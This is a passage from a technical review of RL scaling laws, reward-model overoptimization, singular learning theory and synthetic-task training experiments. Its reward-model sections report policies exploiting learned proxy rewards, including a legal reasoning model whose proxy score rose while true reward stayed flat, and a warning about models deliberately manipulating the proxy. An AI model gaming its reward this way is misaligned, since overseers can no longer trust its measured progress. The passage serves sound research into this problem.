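The fitted ceilings are less reliable than the short-range forecasts. For the mixed run on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the fitted ceiling was 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute in training steps. For the mathematics run on the same benchmark, the fitted ceiling was 1.0 and the midpoint was beyond a million GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the data barely constrain a midpoint so far outside the observed range.

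Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) extrapolated much further in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind paper, but for small game-playing agents rather than language models. They trained the agents with A2C, an older RL algorithm, in the games Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted their laws to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, checked them at 10¹⁸, and then trained one configuration per game at 10¹⁹.

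The average game score extrapolated poorly, because the points a game awards do not track progress smoothly. Zheng and colleagues replaced it with an Elo rating, as in chess. Two agents play the same set of levels separately, and the one with the higher score on a level wins it. The rating rose roughly in a straight line with log compute:

| Game | Predicted at 10¹⁸ | Best found at 10¹⁸ | Predicted at 10¹⁹ | Achieved at 10¹⁹ |
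|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1,152 | 1,111 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 2,043 | 2,088 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

An error of 80 points at 10¹⁹ means that an agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one 61% of the time instead of 50%. That is fairly accurate for a hundredfold extrapolation. The Craftax agent scored 54.0% of the maximum, compared with a previous best of 20.6%. But for agents of the size the laws recommended, going from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ added less than predicted, with 210 points instead of 241 in Starpilot and only 123 instead of 224 in Craftax. The Craftax trend may be flattening, or the recommended settings may have been worse at that scale.

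A straight line in Elo is not evidence for a straight line in reward. Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning, so if it rises by s points for each tenfold increase in compute, the chance of beating a fixed opponent is

$$W(C) = \frac{1}{1+(C_0/C)^{s/400}},$$

where C₀ is the compute at which the two are equal. This is the log-sigmoid law with R₀ = 0, A = 1 and B of about 0.6. The ceiling is known in advance here, which makes extrapolation easier than it is for a pass rate.

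Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law. In Craftax, a larger model did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Around the middle budget, agents learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting enemies on the first level. The researchers suggest that replacing one skill with another needs little extra capacity, so the smaller model gained more from the additional data it could process. Averaging over many tasks may hide such irregularities. *EdgeBench* (2026) fitted log-sigmoid curves to the scores of AI agents working on 134 tasks for 12 hours, and the curves fit better when the scores were averaged over more tasks.

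### Held-out problems and other tasks

Khatri and colleagues measure the pass rate in their law on problems held out from the training dataset. This is the right choice for a clean curve and guards against simple memorization, but it doesn't show how the model will do on anything else. In their smaller-batch runs, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the held-out pass rate kept rising. Two runs with similar held-out curves can therefore differ in how well they generalize beyond the dataset.

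Tan and colleagues found that the benefits of mathematics training extended to easier and harder mathematics benchmarks, but barely to code or science questions. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run also made Qwen less accurate at deciding which requests to refuse, as the previous section described. A run with these side effects can have the same R₀, A, B and C_mid as a run without them. To forecast performance on another task, a developer has to measure performance on that task during training and fit a separate curve, and such curves proved less reliable.

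### When the reward is a learned model

For mathematics problems, the checker's result is usually close to what the developer wants. For open-ended answers, developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer. The policy can then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first carefully measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and optimized language models against the proxies.

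They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. In RL, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The gain in true reward followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The true reward rises, peaks at d* = e^(α/β − 1), and is back where it started at e·d*, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The proxy's score keeps climbing throughout. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and later. A KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given distance and worked much like stopping early.

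Gao and colleagues also studied *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The law for this method is d(α − βd). They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for values up to 60,000. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises the true reward by a fixed fraction of the proxy gain,

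$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})},$$

which is always positive. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. For the true reward to fall, the proxy must go wrong in a more systematic way. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those the proxy trained on. A proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, for example, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They warned that the laws might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

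The same formula also fits DPO-style training, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

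$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the bound. More data helps slowly: going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%. The predicted dependence on M fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with R² between 97% and 99%. These experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of answers, so the law still needs a test in full RL. The bound also flattens where Gao and colleagues' curve falls, so it limits the possible gain without predicting the damage from going too far.

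One remedy is to collect new judgements and update the proxy during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a fresh proxy, would add βd log k to the true reward. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updating a proxy that predicted only numerical scores brought it back into line with the expert's judgements, but the policy over-optimized it again within 200 steps in every round. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback held up better.

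Sometimes the true reward never rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy reward based on surface features of its answers. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Testing on held-out cases would not reveal this if the same proxy scored them. A scaling law could forecast the measured reward accurately even if the model was not getting better at law.

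## Singular learning theory after pretraining

Two models can reach the same loss or reward in different ways and then behave differently on new inputs. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory*, which compares such solutions. It assigns each solution a complexity based on the shape of the loss around its weights, and describes how the trade-off between complexity and loss changes as data accumulate. Researchers first applied it to networks trained on fixed data, and in 2026 they extended it to reinforcement learning, reward models and low-rank fine-tuning.

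### Complexity as volume

A model is *singular* if many settings of its weights compute the same function. For example, the output of a deep linear network with two scalar weights, a and b, depends on the weights only through their product. If the target product is 1, every point on the curve ab = 1 is an equally good solution, including a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5. Neural networks have many such redundancies, so counting their weights overstates their complexity.

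The *local learning coefficient* (LLC), written λ, measures volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. For small ε, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

Halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ. If the data determine all d weights, the loss usually rises quadratically in every direction. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2. In the two-weight example, the region is a strip around a curve, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is ½ instead of 1. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance adds ¼ to λ, and a direction with no effect on the loss adds nothing.

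The theory applies to Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all weight settings, called the *posterior*. After n samples, the posterior probability of w is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL_n(w)), where L_n is the average loss on the samples. Most of the probability near a solution comes from settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, and their volume is roughly n^(−λ). The region's total probability is therefore proportional to e^(−nL_n(w*)) n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is Watanabe's *free energy*,

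$$F_n \approx n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n .$$

The solution with the lower free energy is more probable. With few samples, the complexity term can determine which solution that is, but the loss term grows faster with the number of samples and eventually dominates.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 50. At 10,000 samples their free energies are 5,092 and 5,361, so the simple solution is far more probable. At 100,000 samples they are 50,115 and 49,576, and the complex one is. The preference flips where

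$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{50-10}{0.50-0.49} = 4{,}000,$$

which gives about 43,000 samples. The change is abrupt: roughly 1,000 additional samples take the odds from 100 to 1 for the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it. This is the theory's picture of learning in stages. In deep linear networks, by contrast, stages arise because gradients are small near saddle points.

### Estimating the LLC

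Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a large network, so researchers sample weight settings near the trained ones. They start at w* and take gradient steps with random noise added, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The aim is to draw settings with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big),$$

where β controls how strongly the loss confines the samples and γ how strongly they stay close to w*. The estimate is

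$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average sampled loss} - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

In a quadratic valley, each direction constrained by the data raises the average loss by about 1/(2nβ), which correctly adds ½ to the estimate.

In supervised training, the evidence for stages comes mostly from small models. Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in the LLC of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters coincided with new linguistic abilities. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies similar stages in small transformers that learn to fit a line to examples in their input. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) includes much larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

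### Regret in place of loss

Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset whose likelihood could define a posterior. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replace the loss with *regret*, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the policy's own:

$$G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w).$$

The posterior probability of w is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nG_n(w)), where G_n estimates the regret from n episodes. Those episodes may come from earlier versions of the policy, so G_n weights each episode by the ratio of its probability under w to its probability under the policy that generated it. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the actions.

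The free energy formula still holds when regret replaces loss, with λ now measuring the volume of weights with nearly the same regret. The proof requires that no episode's return can exceed the best expected return from its starting state. A deterministic environment meets this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy, but many environments with random outcomes do not. Training spends its early plateaus near suboptimal solutions, where the formula also requires a condition on the variance of the regret estimates that researchers have to check case by case.

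To test the theory, they trained a 15-layer convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The environment has only 14,520 states, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. They estimated the LLC in 25 runs with the cheese placed at random in 60% of episodes:

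| Stage | Behaviour | Average LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition the regret fell sharply and the LLC rose, as the theory predicts. Late in the third stage, the LLC gradually fell while the policy stayed the same, which suggests that the weights implementing the policy were becoming simpler.

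The stages also depended on the discount factor, the constant that multiplies the reward for each step the mouse takes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and random placement in 60% or 70% of episodes, training skipped the second stage. This fits the formula, because when the factor is close to 1, delay reduces the reward only slightly and the agent gains less by leaving the first stage.

These results support the predicted direction of change, but the theory did not predict when the transitions would happen. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for the 25 runs to maximize the number with two transitions, so the table doesn't show how common such stages are. The network also started from random weights, whereas a language model already has most of its abilities when reinforcement learning starts.

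If training stops in the second stage, the agent heads for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. On the Bayesian account, this simpler policy can be the more probable one at that amount of data, which Elliott and colleagues consider important for alignment. The usual explanation would instead be that optimization had not finished.

### The complexity of low-rank fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains only a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. LoRA is singular by construction, since doubling B and halving A leaves the correction unchanged. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, calculate how this affects λ.

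For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 parameters. If the data determined all of them, λ would be 32,768. Ferry and colleagues recover a known formula for low-rank regression when the network's outputs can distinguish the relevant corrections. Here it gives λ = 32,736 if the right correction has rank 8, but only 16,376 if the pretrained matrix is already right, because setting either B or A to zero then leaves the other almost entirely free.

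The frozen network can add further redundancy because some corrections have no effect on the output, for instance when the layer never receives inputs in the relevant direction or when later layers remove the correction's effect. The same r can therefore correspond to different complexities in different layers, and experiments on small networks and transformers found large differences between layers. The derivation assumes that fine-tuning is lazy, with the model linear in its weights near the pretrained ones. It describes the complexity of the possible solutions but gives little information about how training moves between them.

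### Choosing data to produce a wanted solution

If data determine which solution is most probable, developers could in principle choose data to get the solution they want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, propose a way to do this based on *susceptibilities*. A susceptibility measures how much some property φ of the model would change if a training example z counted slightly more:

$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi(w),\;\ell_z(w)-L(w)\big].$$

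Here ℓ_z is the loss on that example, L is the average loss, and the covariance is over weight settings sampled from the posterior near the trained model. If φ tends to be high in the settings that do well on z, giving z more weight in training should raise φ. The same samples can be used to compute susceptibilities for every example without retraining.

Arranging these numbers in a matrix χ, with a row for each property and a column for each example, gives a linear approximation, dμ = χ dh. The vector dh lists changes to the data and dμ the resulting changes in the average properties. *Patterning* runs this backwards. A developer specifies dμ, and

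$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

gives the smallest change to the data that should produce it, where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the *induction circuit*, a group of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. Using the same 3-million-parameter architecture as Hoogland and colleagues, they identified the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit and multiplied their contribution to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models for each multiplier. A multiplier of 0 almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while multipliers above 1 made it form earlier. Models with a multiplier of 1 usually had one induction head, and those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. This is a fairly easy test, because many theories would predict that more training on repeated sequences helps a model learn to copy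 them.

In their second experiment, whose outcome was less obvious, small transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a model could classify every training example correctly just by counting. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because it will reject them if it checks nesting and accept them if it only counts.

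Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. They generated more examples of each kind and trained 100 models on each dataset:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more strings that are almost nested | 0.4% |
| With more strings that have almost equal counts | 49.7% |

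Adding almost-nested strings raised the LLC of the nesting rule, as intended, and all 100 models learned to count. Adding almost-equal strings also shifted the models in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet had designed these strings to make the counting rule more complex, but the LLC fell for both rules, and fell more for nesting. The linear approximation holds for very small changes to the data, and these changes may have been too large.

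### Patterning a 9-billion-parameter reward model

Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to reduce this bias in a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, which they trained on 74,508 preference pairs. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers written in different styles. In its Easy split, the right answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one. In the Hard split, the wrong answer is longer or more formatted, and in the Normal split, both answers have the same style.

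They asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard, calculated a multiplier for every training pair, and retrained the model. A second version set separate goals for each split in five areas, such as code and safety, for a total of 15. These are the accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
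| Reweighted with 3 goals | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted with 15 goals | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three goals, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Overall accuracy didn't improve, because the model lost about as much on Easy as it gained on Hard, which is roughly what weakening a preference for style should do. Reweighting by length alone worked much worse. It made the model more accurate on Hard than on Easy and reduced its score far more on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

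The multipliers also helped explain a serious side effect. RM-Bench includes prompts that look alarming but that a model should answer, and accuracy on the Easy version of these fell by 44 points. Wang and colleagues suspected that the problem came from training pairs in which the better answer was a full response and the worse one a short refusal. They found 2,112 such pairs, whose multipliers averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. When they reset these multipliers to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13 points and the improvement on Hard remained. The version with 15 goals avoided most of the problem without this reset.

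Without being recalculated, the multipliers also raised accuracy on Hard for other sizes of Gemma 2, by 16.0 points for the 2B model and 13.6 for the 27B model. For Llama 3.1 8B the gain was only 2.8 points. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs. A competing method that needs no training achieved a gain of up to 13.2 points on a different reward model.

The theory guided this work less than the formula suggests. The requested changes in loss were about as large as the losses themselves, far beyond the range where a linear approximation is reliable. In the first version, about 5% of the multipliers were negative, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They chose the goals and the overall strength by trying several settings and consulting both benchmarks, so neither benchmark is a held-out test. They describe the usefulness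 of the predicted direction at this strength as an empirical finding, not a consequence of the theory.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point, so it can fail to reach a solution that is highly probable under the posterior, which covers all weight settings. Whether the geometry of singular learning theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects is a central open question, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026).

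One reply is that noise makes gradient descent behave approximately like a posterior sampler. Another is that patterning works under ordinary training, although the bracket experiment showed that an intervention can succeed for reasons other than the ones that motivated it.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, make a more limited claim about *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training data and much later begins to generalize. The dataset doesn't grow during this time, so a larger n cannot explain the change. In their account, the LLC determines which of two low-loss solutions is more probable, and the optimizer determines when the network moves between them. The LLC is lower for the generalizing solution, so it falls during this transition, whereas it rose in the gridworld. Both directions are compatible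 with the free energy formula, but a developer cannot use the formula to predict when either change will occur.

The LLC also has some meaning outside Bayesian learning. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that at a local minimum, the number of directions with positive curvature is at most twice the LLC. It also uses the LLC to bound how many functions are needed to approximate all those near the solution, and this bound doesn't depend explicitly on the number of weights. These results support the LLC as a measure of complexity but don't establish which solution training will reach.

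### Sampler settings and curvature

Estimates of the LLC depend on the sampler's settings. Carroll and colleagues chose theirs by trying a grid of values, some of which made the sampler diverge. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested several samplers on deep linear networks, where the true LLC is known. Every sampler gave noisier estimates at certain special weight values than at typical ones, and in one case the estimates were too low.

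A quadratic loss shows where the dependence comes from. If the curvature in direction i is μ_i, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i+\gamma}.$$

A direction with nβμ_i equal to 10γ adds 0.45, close to the full ½, while one with nβμ_i equal to γ/10 adds 0.05. The total gives an unambiguous count of constrained directions only if there is a clear gap between steep and flat ones.

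In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found no such gap in Pythia-1B, an open language model. Over part of the range they examined, increasing nβ tenfold made the quadratic estimate about four times as large. Standard sampler settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When the samples were pulled close enough to prevent this, the pull determined them almost entirely.

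They also point out that the formula above uses only curvature. For a language model, this curvature is the *Fisher information*, a much older tool that measures how quickly the predictions change as the weights move. Earlier estimates for large language models had not separated the LLC from the Fisher information, so they could not show that singular learning theory added anything.

Ji and colleagues examined all 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers of Pythia-1B at 154 points in pretraining, using the task of completing nested brackets. They had already used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 components that performs this task. They kept their samples in a region where the model's predictions barely changed and the loss was almost exactly quadratic. At one representative setting, adding the next correction to the quadratic approximation changed the estimate by a median of 0.03%.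 Fisher information was therefore enough to calculate the estimate in this region. A model with a quadratic loss can still be singular, because the loss can be flat in many directions.

They then compared the geometry with each component's importance, measured by how much removing its output changed the predictions. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. The correlation with the typical component's importance was almost the same, at 0.50, so most of this was a trend across the whole model.

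The count of constrained directions, the quantity closest to the LLC, was more informative about individual components. Changes in a component's count had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in its own importance and 0.13 with changes in the typical component's importance. Yet for the 26 components in the circuit, the correlation with their own importance was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrained, which a count cannot detect. A simpler curvature measure, the sensitivity of the predictions to scaling a component's output, had a correlation of 0.97 with importance across all components.

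The standard sampler's estimates still tracked something the local measurements missed, the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a correlation of 0.46. Earlier LLC curves may therefore contain information about development even if they don't measure the LLC. The study covers one model and mainly one artificial task. On brackets in natural text, the correlation between estimated LLC and importance at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

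Nobody has made the same comparison for a model after reinforcement learning or for the Gemma reward model. Wang and colleagues tested the reward model's improvement by retraining, so it doesn't depend on how that comparison would turn out. But a curvature-based method that needs less compute might have chosen similar multipliers.

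## Small synthetic-task experiments that run the whole pipeline

None of the theories so far covers a whole training pipeline, but researchers can build a small copy of one and experiment on it. They write a program that generates the training text, so they know every fact and reasoning step in it, and train a small model on that text from scratch. They can then change one stage, hold the others fixed, and see how the final model differs. This is much harder with an ordinary language model, whose pretraining text contains trillions of tokens and is often secret.

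### Facts about invented people

One origin of the method is the paper series *Physics of Language Models*. For Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

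The model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly with one biography per person, and 96.6% with five biographies per person that gave the same facts in different words and a different order. Larger models and longer pretraining did not fix the low accuracy with one biography. The problem was also not visible during pretraining, since the model predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy.

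To find the cause, they trained a simple classifier to predict the attributes from the model's hidden vectors. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the text reached the point just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences, so it could not retrieve the employer from a question that gave only the person's name. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

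The order of training mattered too. When pretraining included the questions about half of the people, the model answered 86.6% of the test questions correctly, even with one biography per person.

### Arithmetic problems of known difficulty

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, applied the method to a pipeline that ends in RL. Their program generates a graph in which each node is a quantity and each link is an arithmetic dependence, such as a zoo having twice as many elephants as lions. The number of operations sets the difficulty. A template then turns the graph into a story about a zoo, a city's schools or a film festival, so the same reasoning can appear in different contexts.

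A second program converts each written solution back into a graph. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right, which rules out the lucky guesses that make coverage on AIME hard to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained the 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. RL worked best on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. It raised Pass@128 by up to 42 points, and the improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. When the RL problems had 17 to 20 operations, the reward stalled, as one would expect, because GRPO gives no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

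On problems from the pretraining range, RL raised Pass@1 but never Pass@128. The base model's Pass@128 was already close to 100% on these problems, so it had almost no room to rise. The result is therefore weak evidence that RL only sharpens existing abilities.

The gains on harder problems also do not settle the dispute over whether RL adds abilities, because RL could have produced those gains just by making familiar operations more reliable.

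### How much pretraining exposure transfer needs

In a second experiment, the model learned problems of every length in one context but saw only the simplest two-operation problems in another. RL then used both contexts equally. When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL did not improve the model in that context. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, and Pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

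The 1% figure depends on the setup. In a variant where the rare context included problems of every length, 0.1% of pretraining was enough for substantial transfer, even when RL never used that context. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the rare context's share of the data from that of its token count. In a run of 10 billion tokens, 1% is 100 million tokens, but in the K2 flagship's pretraining it would be 151 billion.

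### Mid-training and RL on a fixed budget

For the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. They converted RL into an equivalent number of training tokens,

$$T_{\mathrm{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L,$$

where N is the number of problems, r the number of answers sampled for each and L the maximum length. With r = 6 and L = 2,048, one RL problem costs as much as 20,480 tokens of mid-training.

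Mid-training followed by RL did 10.8% better than RL alone on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Using 20% of the budget for RL and the rest for mid-training gave the best Pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using 80% for RL worked better on the harder ones.

The advantage also depended on the size of the budget. With the equivalent of 4.2 billion tokens, the 80% split had the best Pass@128 on the hardest problems, but from 8.4 billion tokens upwards, RL alone had the best Pass@128. The 80% split still had the best Pass@1, so mid-training continued to make the model more reliable. Extrapolating from the smaller budget would therefore have given the wrong prediction for Pass@128, even with the same model and task.

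### Which format reinforcement learning selects

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) also controlled everything the model saw, but they used existing mathematics datasets instead of generated tasks. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mixtures of mathematical text and three sets of worked solutions. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, each in a different style, while OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. A program can identify which dataset an answer resembles from its style.

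After pretraining on all three, the 150-million-parameter model produced a mixture of formats. During RL on grade-school problems, it switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass through the data, and its accuracy rose most during this switch. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end. A stronger KL penalty preserved some answers in ordinary language, with similar Pass@1 and no fall in Pass@64.

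A simple calculation suggests which format should win. Suppose the model uses formats A and B with probabilities π_A and π_B, and succeeds with fixed probabilities a and b when it uses them. Under plain policy gradient, the gap between their logits changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\phi_A-\phi_B) = 2\,\pi_A\pi_B\,(a-b),$$

so the more accurate format always gains, even if it starts out rare. Most of the experiments agree. In one, 62% of the base model's answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM format, and TinyGSM won.

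When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the base model began RL with a similar mixture of formats, and TinyGSM was again more accurate. This time OpenMathInstruct1 became the dominant format during RL, and overall accuracy fell. The starting frequencies and accuracies were not enough to predict this outcome. The calculation treats a and b as constants, but RL changes how well the model uses each format as well as how often.

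The format that came to dominate also depended on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on the same three datasets, shifted to ordinary language, even though that was initially its rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM. Extrapolating from the small model would therefore have correctly predicted that one format would take over, but would have picked the wrong format.

### Overlapping the stages

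The unified training study by Song and colleagues includes a controlled experiment that covers every training stage up to and including RL. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text and 510 million tokens of worked logic puzzles, then used RL to train them on new combinations of the same reasoning steps. Some models went through these stages in order. Others saw the worked puzzles during the last part of pretraining and, in most cases, again during RL.

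Before RL, the staged model used for comparison was more accurate on the standard puzzles than any of the mixed models. After RL, the best mixed models solved more puzzles than the best staged model, including puzzles larger than any in training. A developer who chose a starting point for RL by its accuracy would have picked the wrong model. Mixing also preserved what the model had learned from ordinary text, while separate mid-training raised its loss on that text.

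Song and colleagues then tried mixing real web text, code, mathematics and reasoning traces into RL on mathematics problems, using a 0.76-billion-parameter model. Mixing still protected against forgetting, but it no longer improved accuracy. As they mixed in more text, accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same or fell slightly, and accuracy in coding fell. But the models trained with mixing learned better from a later round of RL on coding. Song and colleagues write that their compute comparisons are not yet predictive scaling laws.

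### Checks on larger models

The advice to rewrite pretraining text in varied ways has some support at larger scale. Nemotron-CC, a web dataset from Nvidia, includes text rewritten by language models. Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models, each on 1 trillion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on Nemotron-CC scored on average 3 points higher than a model trained on one dataset without rewritten text, and 7 points higher than a model trained on another. Nemotron-CC also uses different quality filters, so rewriting may not explain the whole gain.

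Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that capacity predictions from such experiments held for general-purpose models of up to 13 billion parameters. However, these models learned entirely from synthetic text, so the test only partly resembled an ordinary pipeline.

The evidence on mid-training is mixed. *PRISM* (2026) supports Zhang and colleagues with results from real open models. RL applied directly to the base model left AIME scores near zero, and RL was much more effective after mid-training. Adding science text to mid-training led to gains of 17 to 28 points on a science benchmark during RL, while changing the mixture of RL problems had less effect.

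*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared two versions of a model for software tasks, one of which had an extra 100 billion tokens of mid-training. After SFT, that version solved 63.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and the other solved 61.2%. The version with extra mid-training was still ahead after 20 steps of RL, at 63.0% to 60.4%, but the run was too short to show whether mid-training increases the gains from RL.

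In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), supervised mid-training made Qwen3-8B-Base worse. RL on the mid-training data then raised average accuracy to 36.6%, slightly above the base model's 35.7%. Qwen's pretraining data, which its developers have not fully disclosed, may already have included most of what mid-training could offer. That would fit the small experiments, but it is a post hoc explanation.

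*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also supports the importance of pretraining exposure. It applied RL to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining and found that targeted pretraining data mattered more than model size. On grade-school mathematics, RL without SFT was competitive with the standard pipeline. Direct RL did poorly in *PRISM*, but that result was on AIME, which is far harder, and a base model is much less likely to produce a correct answer there for RL to reinforce. None of these studies tested the 1% threshold.

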